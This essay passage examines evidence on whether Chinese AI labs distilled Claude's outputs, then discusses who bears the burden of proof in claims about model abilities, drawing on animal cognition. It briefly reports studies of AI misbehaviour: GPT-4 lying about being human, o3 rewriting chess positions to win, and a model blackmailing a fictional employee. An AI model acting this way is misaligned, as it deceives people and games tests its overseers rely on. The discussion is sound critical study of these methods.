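For comparison, Lambert and his colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open American model, on about 20 billion tokens. The two laboratories would have collected 8 to 20 times as much, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That amount is at least plausible, since Anthropic says it has blocked trillions of tokens from the networks involved, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation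 attacks against Claude*.

The amount of new text may have been far smaller. Moonshot and MiniMax were mainly interested in how Claude writes code and uses tools over many steps. In such work, a program typically sends the model the whole record of the task with each request, and the model adds a short next step, so most of the tokens in an exchange repeat earlier ones. If each exchange contributed only 1,000 new tokens, the February total would be 16.4 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset.

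Even an exact count of the outputs a laboratory collected would not measure how much they improved its model. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on a thousand reasoning traces gained far more than the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on millions of tokens of conversation. Lambert points out that much distillation uses many tokens to clean and refine existing data, so a laboratory may keep only a small part of what it collects. He also says that fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is itself a research problem.

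The effect of distillation on DeepSeek's models is hard to judge from the number of exchanges. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on V4, its next major model. He may have been right, since a large model with its own reinforcement learning has less to gain than the small models usually used in distillation experiments. But some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a grade can influence training even if it is only a few tokens long. The figure is also out of date, because Anthropic later attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek over a two-week period.

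Zhipu's case is closer to a known experiment. Infobae reports that Zhipu held 770,609 exchanges in ten days aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek used a similar number of samples from R1 (800,000) to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners. Zhipu may well have obtained enough data to improve its own model's reasoning, if most of the exchanges produced a usable trace and its model still had as much to learn as the Qwen and Llama models did.

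### How much the outputs helped

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and Reuters reports no measurement from any of them.

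The best technical argument against the official's view concerns reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that most of the computation goes to generating the model's own attempts, which Claude cannot do for Kimi. Chinese laboratories' published research shows that they are very good at this training, so on this view American outputs mainly provide a starting point for reinforcement learning.

The argument shows that a laboratory cannot produce a leading reasoning model just by copying answers, but the copied answers may still have contributed a lot. Without a cold start, reinforcement learning may achieve nothing on the hardest tasks, and in Dong and colleagues' experiment most of the benefit of on-policy distillation appeared only after reinforcement learning. An American model can also grade attempts or help build practice tasks for the reinforcement learning itself.

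Some researchers think the American contribution is minor because a laboratory could replace it. It could hire experts to write out their reasoning, as American laboratories do at great expense, and China has plenty of experts. It could use traces from other Chinese models, although these may in turn have learned from American ones. Or it could have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct attempts. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, collecting $M$ correct traces takes about

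$$\frac{M}{p}$$

attempts. To get 10,000 correct traces, a model with a success rate of 10% needs 100,000 attempts, while one with a success rate of 0.01% needs 100 million. A stronger teacher therefore saves the most on the tasks where the laboratory's own model is weakest. What it saves is computing power, which is exactly what American export controls are supposed to keep scarce in China. The American outputs may be replaceable and still be worth a lot.

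Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether Chinese companies could make up for having less computing power by training on stronger models' outputs. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that such training could reduce the computation needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the apparent saving in pretraining computation was several-fold on GPQA, a science test, and more than a hundredfold on the MATH benchmark. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was one of several techniques its developers used. OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled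 from larger ones, come close to the originals on some measures. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

What matters for competition is how much more a Chinese laboratory saves than an American one, because American laboratories distill too, mostly from their own larger models. If distillation makes a Chinese laboratory's computing go $k_C$ times as far and an American one's $k_A$ times as far, a tenfold disadvantage becomes

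$$10 \times \frac{k_A}{k_C}$$

If distilling made Chinese laboratories four times as efficient and didn't help American ones, the disadvantage would shrink to a factor of 2.5. If it also doubled the efficiency of American laboratories, the disadvantage would be a factor of 5. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to do a lot of research that they cannot copy.

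### When the gap closed

The timing of China's progress is another clue. SCSP's report compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

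Most of the narrowing therefore happened before 2025. The campaigns in the table with known dates all took place in 2026, when the gap had already nearly closed, so they cannot have caused that narrowing. Chinese laboratories could have collected outputs from American models earlier without anyone noticing, but for most of that period they could have got only ordinary chatbot answers, not the more useful reasoning traces.

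SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish distillation from genuine Chinese engineering. Laboratories that start far behind usually catch up partly by learning which methods work. Epoch AI mentions that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computation. Knowing that something is possible can save years of research, even without access to another model's outputs.

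Anthropic claims more specifically that Zhipu extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, and cites a US government centre's assessment that it is the best open model at hacking. The assessment is evidence that GLM-5.3 has the skill, but not of where the skill came from. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to obtain hacking skills from Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but gave up because Fable's defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu may have got what it needed from Opus or from another company's model, or it may have trained much of the skill itself. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

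### What American developers borrow

Beijing's complaint that American firms do the same is partly right. Lambert says that training on the outputs of any model one does not own is arguably distillation, and that Olmo 3's developers relied heavily on model-generated text. Until late 2024, many American academics and builders of open models worried about terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to develop competing models. Most had stopped worrying by then, and Lambert knows of no action against any smaller developer.

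American companies also benefit from Chinese research, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and models. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and Microsoft used a variant of GRPO for MAI-Thinking-1.

SCSP bases its objection on authorisation. DeepSeek invited others to use its published work, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and says that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts. This difference matters for deciding who behaved badly, but it doesn't affect how much a model learned, because the same traces improve a student model by the same amount whether its developer bought them, downloaded them or obtained them by deception.

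### Stronger than the supposed teacher

Chinese models sometimes outperform the American ones they supposedly copied. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. This was the highest score of any model the company measured. Defenders of Chinese laboratories can fairly say that Kimi did not reach that score merely by reproducing Claude's answers.

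Even if Moonshot's model outperforms Claude, it may have learned from Claude, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly, he says, because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Moonshot more likely combined outside data with a lot of its own reinforcement learning, which suits command-line tasks because a program can check whether they succeeded.

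### A switch to private tests

Public benchmarks may make Chinese models look better than they are. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories treat benchmarks differently from American laboratories, which makes their models appear somewhat closer to the frontier. Epoch AI says that distilled models may be especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Private tests offer a way to check, because laboratories cannot practise on questions they have never seen.

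On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests. For the first time most of the index, 60%, came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version, 4.3, and 12 points behind on version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's parameters but had not yet done so. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 did best, with 32.

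*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but version 5 also spread American models further apart. Artificial Analysis runs each model at several effort settings, which control how much the model computes before it answers. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 to 20.

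This is a useful control because a model has the same training data at every effort setting, so memorised questions cannot easily explain why its low-effort and high-effort scores moved apart. Extra work must raise scores more on the new tests. If the gap between Kimi and the leader had grown by the same proportion, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. It grew to 12, so something else probably hurt Kimi too, although rounding makes any calculation based on a 3-point gap unreliable.

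Kimi's individual scores do not fit the idea that practice on public questions was the main reason. If it had been, Kimi should have done relatively badly on the private tests and better on the others.

| Test | Described as private | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best American model | Kimi's score as a share of the best American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software) | Yes | 25.5% | 46% | 55% |
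| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Yes | 45% | 72% | 63% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | No | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 34% | 63% | 54% |

Relative to the best American model, Kimi did about as well on the two private tests as on the two others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results fit the theory even less. It scored 28% on the private FrontierCode, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. However, Terminal-Bench-Science may also have been unfamiliar, even though it is not private. It was new to the index, so laboratories may have had little reason to train for it.

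Artificial Analysis also changed what the index covers, dropping three tests and adding two, and science now counts for a quarter of the total. Some tests measure recall of obscure facts, which is usually weaker in smaller models. Scores also depend heavily on the amount of computation used per answer. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest setting, well below Kimi. A developer can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to copying. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, only 4 points more than Kimi.

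Even if practice on public tests explained the whole drop, that would not show that the Chinese models had copied American ones, because a laboratory can train on benchmark-like problems without using Claude. If Moonshot had distilled Claude's general ability into Kimi, Kimi's scores should have stayed fairly high on new questions. The lower scores on version 5 therefore suggest, if anything, that Chinese models had acquired less of American models' ability than the older index implied. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows how Kimi would have scored without any American data.

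### Losing access

The claim that Chinese models needed American outputs requires a different kind of evidence. R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 make it unlikely that a developer with enough processors needs another company's reasoning traces to build a good reasoning model, but Chinese laboratories have fewer processors. A sudden loss of access to American models would provide the best evidence, and something like that may have happened in October 2026.

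Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning, and says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If American outputs are the main source of Chinese progress, future Chinese models should be weaker as a result. If those outputs mainly supply a cold start, the effect should be greatest on new kinds of task, because laboratories can reuse old data or their own models' traces for familiar ones. If the outputs contribute little, the reduction should have little effect.

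These predictions are hard to test because Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. If distillers disguised their traffic so well that Anthropic went from recognising 90% of it to 9%, Anthropic would record a 90% fall even if the amount of extraction stayed the same. Better disguise probably does not explain the whole reduction, since some of the new measures directly restrict access to Claude's reasoning, but outsiders cannot check how much of the reduction is real.

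The remaining use could also be substantial. If Alibaba's use fell by the same percentages, its 151 million exchanges in three months would become 1.5 to 15 million. The upper figure nearly equals the combined total for the three laboratories in the February disclosure, and even the lower one is almost twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to distill R1. The laboratories also keep everything they collected earlier and can turn to other American companies' models.

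It is too early to look for an effect from the cut. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. That was eleven days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had introduced its methods over the preceding months, so they may have affected the end of Kimi's training, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its data by then. Kimi's 12-point deficit on the new index therefore cannot be attributed to the cut.

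A growing gap would also be easy to misread. By November a new American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 65 on the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, had grown from 12 points to 19 within weeks, but only because Anthropic had released a better model. A fair comparison would measure how much Chinese models that began training after the cut improved on their predecessors.

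That comparison became harder on 16 November, when the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, the shortage of chips and the loss of Claude's outputs will both be plausible causes. Comparing the laboratories with each other might help to separate the two causes. If losing Claude's outputs contributed, the laboratories that relied on Claude most should slow down more than the others, provided that both groups lost about the same share of their chips and neither switched to training on another model's outputs.

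## Who has to show what?

Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has shown whether Moonshot's Kimi models owe much of their performance to Claude, so the outcome depends on which company has the burden of proof. The same is often true of arguments about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, or whether a model came up with a proof itself.

### Two duties and a standard

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. If that duty isn't met, nobody else has to accept the claim. English and American courts split this duty in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Only the burden of production can pass back and forth between the sides during a trial.

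The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a court accepts it. In most civil cases, anything above 50% is enough. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard, although courts do not give it an official number.

A presumption is a conclusion that a court draws from some simpler fact unless someone produces evidence against it. If a sender proves that she posted a letter, for instance, a court may presume that it arrived. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, one of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the other side must then produce evidence that it did not. But the burden of persuasion stays with the side that had it originally. If the sender had to prove that the letter arrived and the evidence is evenly balanced, she still loses.

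People who argue about AI apply rules about who must show what, mostly without stating them. Five such rules are common.

### Imitation as the default

Many sceptics hold that a model's ability came from imitation unless someone proves otherwise. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Training makes every language model reproduce text that people or other models wrote.
2. Reproducing such text can look like reasoning or invention.
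3. Observers easily mistake the appearance for the real thing.
4. Therefore anyone who claims more than imitation must first rule imitation out.

The rule has a long history in the study of animals. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. This principle became known as Morgan's canon. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose. The dog may understand the latch, or it may have pushed at the gate until something worked.

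The standard warning is Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. His trainer was unknowingly giving him cues. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a larger failure of the same kind. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught apes to sign and reported remarkable results, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's sentences was 16 signs long and consisted only of repeated requests for an orange.

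Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, have repeated these mistakes. In one widely quoted story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to the worker about being human, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. One study reported that models cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, even though a move can be unexpected because it is bad.

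These cases strongly support the premise about observers, but not the conclusion. Terrace defeated the claims about apes by collecting evidence for a simpler explanation, not just by pointing out that one was possible. Summerfield and colleagues say that most methods so far are too weak for strong claims in either direction, not that current models cannot scheme.

Fitzpatrick separates two readings of Morgan's canon that people often confuse. Under the first, a researcher should accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the facts. Under the second, she should only hold off on accepting the higher one. He calls the first "armchair denialism" because it lets a researcher reject the higher explanation just by thinking up a lower one. Similarly, a critic who says that a proof might have been in the training data has given a reason not to credit the system with it yet, but has not shown that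 it was there.

Defaults can also stop people from investigating. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees tell each other where food is. Throughout that time, he could have settled for a simpler explanation, that bees just follow the scent of those returning to the hive. Fitzpatrick suspects that if he had, we might never have discovered the bees' communication system.

A better argument for a default is Morgan's own, as Clatterbuck and Sober reconstruct it. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, so the lower faculty must be at least as common. The same is true of language models, since any model that can invent can also imitate. But the sceptic needs to show that imitation alone is more probable than imitation plus something else. If $P(L)$ is the probability that a system has the lower faculty and $P(H)$ the probability that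 it also has the higher one, then

$$P(L \text{ only}) = P(L) - P(H)$$

Every language model imitates, so $P(L)$ is 1. Imitation alone is therefore the more likely explanation only if $P(H)$ is below one half, which is what the sceptic set out to show.

Morgan also believed that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. In training, this would mean that a model does not develop a method for problems whose answers it has already memorised. This is sometimes false. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss small networks that learned clock-face addition, in which 9 + 5 is 2. A network can memorise answers and also form a general method, and the memorised answers may then interfere with the method until later training removes them.

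Anyone who investigates a new ability should still test imitation as one possible explanation, because every language model had the opportunity to imitate.

### No default

The alternative is that neither explanation wins by default when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a drug trial, researchers keep the assumption that the drug does nothing, called the null hypothesis, unless the results would be very surprising if it were true. Bausman and Halina (2018) explain in *Not Null Enough* that the design of the experiment justifies this default. Because the researchers assigned patients to the two groups at random, they can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The claim that a model imitated its training data comes with no such calculation. It is a claim about a cause, just like its rival, so calling it the null hypothesis gives it an unjustified advantage.

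Bausman and Halina give the example of chimpanzees, which prefer to steal food that a competitor cannot see. The chimpanzees may keep track of what the competitor sees, or they may have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that an animal with a clear line of sight to food will defend it. Some psychologists call the second explanation the null hypothesis because it is simpler, and say there is no evidence for the first until someone refutes the second.

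Andrews and Huss report in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that researchers generally choose a null hypothesis that denies the animal the ability in question. Nothing in statistics requires this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes their view that "the onus is on the skeptic" to explain why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null.

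The choice of null hypothesis can determine the result. Suppose that a base model fails a problem 128 times in a row. A sceptic's null hypothesis is that the model could already solve it 1% of the time. The probability of 128 failures would then be $0.99^{128}$, or 28%, so the sceptic has no reason to reject the hypothesis. An enthusiast starts with a success rate of 0.1%, low enough to call the ability absent for practical purposes. The probability of the same run would then be 88%, so the enthusiast has no reason to reject that hypothesis either. Both have followed the usual procedure and kept their initial beliefs. It is better to compare the two hypotheses directly. The failures favour the lower rate by about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence.

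Appealing to simplicity doesn't restore the default. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, argues that preferring the simpler theory makes sense only given the background assumptions of a particular inquiry. Saying that a model copied a proof is simpler in that it credits the model with less ability, but more complicated in that it assumes a document that nobody has found.

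The usual reason for favouring the sceptic is that people tend to credit machines with too much ability, but they can also credit them with too little. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways people make this second mistake. One is to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something else may have caused it. In one study, people beat language models at following deeply nested sentences, but only after receiving instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better. The other way is to dismiss a model's method because a person would have used a different one.

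Fitzpatrick proposes replacing Morgan's canon with a symmetrical rule that researchers should accept an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence gives them a reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

*Experiment and Animal Minds* (2022) proposes taking the best-evidenced hypothesis as the null, instead of the simplest. This seems right, and it favours different explanations in different cases, so the two explanations need not start at 50% each. The starting assumption should be recall for an obscure fact, but something else for a puzzle in a programming language that researchers have just invented.

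Byrne's *In Defense of Fishing* (2021) adds that researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by collecting more and better observations before testing anything. Researchers did something like this when they sampled DeepSeek's base model to see whether it already checked its own work.

### Whoever claims a cause must support it

In public disputes, looking at what each person has claimed is often easier than agreeing on a starting probability. "It was distilled" usually means that a teacher's outputs made a difference to the student. "It was learned independently" means that training without those outputs produced the ability. Both are claims about what caused the ability, so anyone who makes either should have to support it by the same standard, while someone who says "I don't know" does not have to prove anything.

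Someone who rejects an accusation for lack of evidence is not claiming that the developer worked independently. Similarly, a court that acquits a defendant finds only that the prosecution failed to prove its case, not that he is innocent. Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not show how much Claude's outputs helped Kimi, but Moonshot still needs evidence for its statement that proprietary innovations drove the model.

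Applying the same standard does not always mean requiring the same amount of evidence. Suppose people agree to accept either claim once it is 95% probable, which means odds of 19 to 1. If they begin by thinking the two claims equally likely, each side needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. If they have good reason to begin with a 20% probability of distillation, the accuser needs a ratio of

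$$\frac{19}{0.2/0.8} = 76$$

while the developer needs only $19 \times 0.2/0.8$, or 4.75. An accuser and a developer will therefore argue about the starting probability, and whoever proposes one should have to give reasons for it. If the final probability is between 5% and 95%, neither claim has met the standard.

Developers can object that the rule is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that a competitor's outputs appear nowhere in trillions of tokens. Lawyers call such a requirement a devil's proof. The difficulty is real, but largely because the claim is too broad. A developer can prove something narrower, such as which datasets it used for fine-tuning, or how much AI-written text an outsider found in a random sample of its pretraining pages.

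If inspectors could reliably recognise AI-written text and found none in 10,000 pages, they could be 95% confident that it made up less than 0.03% of the corpus. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens could still contain up to about 9 billion tokens of it. So the developer could honestly say that such text was rare, but not that it was absent.

### Whoever holds the records must produce them

The accuser has a similar problem, because the best evidence of what a developer trained on is in the developer's own files. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out that a court cannot search for the facts itself and depends on what the parties bring. On this view, a burden of proof divides the work of bringing evidence, and it makes sense to give each part to whoever can do it most easily. Developers have their datasets and training logs, companies that sell access to a model have the account details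 and the requests, and neither side can see the other's records.

Patent law has the same problem. The owner of a patented manufacturing process may see a rival selling the same product but cannot see how the rival makes it. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the rival must show it used a different process. Another is to give the patent owner additional rights.

A presumption would be less drastic. Suppose Anthropic let an independent examiner confirm that a laboratory's staff had run certain accounts and used them to collect millions of reasoning traces. The examiner could presume that the laboratory trained on the traces, and the laboratory would then have to produce its training records. If the evidence were still evenly balanced after that, Anthropic would still have failed to prove its case.

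Companies might abuse this rule by accusing rivals just to see their methods, since a training log can be worth more than the dispute. This is a good reason to require some evidence from the accuser first, and to show the records only to the examiner. The examiner could search the laboratory's fine-tuning data for answers that Anthropic had on file, rather than read all the records. This search would reveal exact copies but miss any answers the laboratory had rewritten.

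A refusal to publish training records is currently only weak evidence of copying, because most laboratories keep their data secret whether they copied or not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of copiers and 30% of honest laboratories would publish their records. A refusal then multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Now suppose that a trusted examiner were available, and that 20% of copiers and 90% of honest laboratories would let the examiner inspect their records. A refusal would then multiply the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

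Accusers also have to produce records. Only Anthropic can show how it linked particular accounts to Alibaba. In the dispute over the bacteriophage enzyme, Anthropic has the records of what went into Claude's training, and the Copenhagen biologists have the dated notes that would show what they knew and when.

### The burden follows the cost of error

Sometimes nobody can produce the records in time, but a company still has to decide whether to close a suspicious account, or a government has to decide whether to punish a foreign laboratory. Under this rule, how much evidence they need depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

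Let $p$ be the probability that the suspicion is correct. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting on a suspicion that is wrong, and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, which means failing to act on one that is right. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

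The threshold is 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 80% if the reverse is true. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss.

The same evidence can therefore justify one action but not another. A 40% probability that an account belongs to a distiller may be enough to limit its requests, because wrongly limiting an ordinary customer does little harm. That probability would not be enough to sanction a laboratory if punishing an innocent one were four times as bad as sparing a guilty one.

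The formula assumes that correct decisions carry no loss and that the only choices are to act or not. Often we can also find out more before deciding. At the 20% threshold, acting and not acting both have an expected loss of 0.8, so a test that settled the question would be worth running if the loss from running it were less than 0.8.

Statisticians have long known that the balance between errors depends on their consequences. Bausman and Halina quote a 1933 paper in which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two founders of hypothesis testing, say that the number of judges who should have to agree before a court convicts someone depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine. Researchers now usually follow a convention instead, accepting a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis and often a 20% chance of keeping a false one.

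The obvious weakness of the rule is that anyone can lower the threshold by exaggerating the danger. A company that calls distillation a threat to national security raises $C_M$ without adding any evidence that distillation took place. Disinterested people also disagree about the right threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposal to require one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species before treating an order of animals as sentient. One critic thought this required too little evidence, while another thought it could require too much.

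But the threshold only governs what people should do, so they can still be honest about what they believe. A company that closes an account on a 25% suspicion should admit that the customer was probably innocent. If it also states how bad it assumed each kind of error to be, others can challenge those assumptions. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful closure, instead of four times as bad, would raise the threshold from 20% to 33%.

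An ability's origin does not affect how dangerous it is. A model that can break into a power company's network can do the same damage whether it copied the skill from Claude or learned it by trial and error. A government assessment that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is very good at hacking is therefore a reason for precautions even if nobody knows how the model got the skill. The origin does matter for other questions, such as whether better protection of Claude's outputs would keep the skill from spreading.

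It can still be hard to tell whether the model has the ability at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test cannot establish whether a model has or lacks an ability. For example, a base model may fail a test of whether it understands that other people can hold false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If overlooking an ability could cause serious harm, a few failed tests are not enough to show that a model is safe. The developer should also try other prompts and allow the model more computation.

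Knowing where a behaviour comes from may also help predict how often it will occur. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee because the story left it no other way to reach its goal. If the model was imitating characters in such stories, it may behave differently in ordinary use. This possibility is a reason to test the model in ordinary use, but it doesn't justify assuming that the model is harmless.

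### Claims that no result could refute

The burden of proof matters only if some possible result would count against the claim. No result can count against a sceptic's claim of "imitation" if the word covers all learning from text. The word would then apply to a model that copied an answer, reused a method or combined several methods, so it would not predict whether the model can solve a new problem.

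An enthusiast can do something similar by calling any unexplained score emergent, meaning that the ability arose during training without anyone putting it there. If a critic finds the source of one answer, the enthusiast can point to another answer. "Emergent" then means only that nobody has found the source yet, so the less people know about the training data, the more abilities count as emergent.

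Researchers who study animals have the same two problems. The encyclopedia quotes one complaint that people can construct an explanation based on simple association for any experimental result after the fact. It quotes another that researchers often define complex cognition "by exclusion", as whatever simple conditioning cannot easily explain.

If the imitation explanation predicts success on altered problems as strongly as it predicts failure, neither result can support it. Both sides therefore need to commit to specific claims before they see the results. Sceptics should say what kind of source the model imitated and what the model will be unable to do if they are right. Enthusiasts should say what the starting model could not do, how many attempts it was given, and which sources the researchers have ruled out.

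Mistakes can be more informative than successes here. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues to study an animal's characteristic errors and limits, not just whether it succeeds at a task. Similar tests for AI systems include changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether a student model repeats its teacher's unusual mistakes.

### What each claim needs

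The rules about claims, records and standards of proof are compatible because they govern different things. Whoever makes a claim should have to persuade others of it. Whoever holds the relevant records should have to produce them once there is enough evidence for the claim to require a response. The standard of proof should depend on what people intend to do with the answer.

The table applies this to the main kinds of claim. The minimum evidence should be enough to make a claim the better-supported one until someone rebuts it. Severe action, such as sanctions, would require more evidence. In the last row, the developer has to show that an ability is absent because overlooking it could do so much harm.

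| Claim | Who should go first | Minimum evidence | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer obtained a teacher's outputs | The company that provides the teacher | Account records that link the developer to the requests, checked by an outsider | Evidence that someone else ran the accounts |
| The developer trained on them | The accuser, then the developer | A planted mark in the student, or large-scale collection with no other plausible purpose | Training records that an independent examiner has checked, or another source for the mark |
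| The training raised performance | Whoever makes the claim | Training runs with and without the outputs, at least on a smaller model | An equally good result without them |
| The model could not have reached that performance without them | Whoever makes the claim | Several serious attempts without a teacher that failed despite similar resources | One success with similar resources |
| The developer worked without a teacher | The developer | A full list of data sources and an outside check of a random sample | The teacher's outputs in the data, or its planted mark in the model |
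| Reinforcement learning added an ability | Whoever makes the claim | Almost no successes in many attempts before training and frequent success afterwards, on problems absent from the training data | Regular success by the starting model with a better prompt |
| The model only recalled an answer | The critic | A matching source for the main steps, or failure on altered problems that are no harder for a control model | Success on new problems that need the same method |
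| A discovery is new and the model's own | The developer | A literature search, the full prompts, the number of attempts and an account of human help | An earlier source or an undisclosed hint |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | The developer, before release | Repeated failures despite determined efforts to bring the ability out | A success that others can reproduce |
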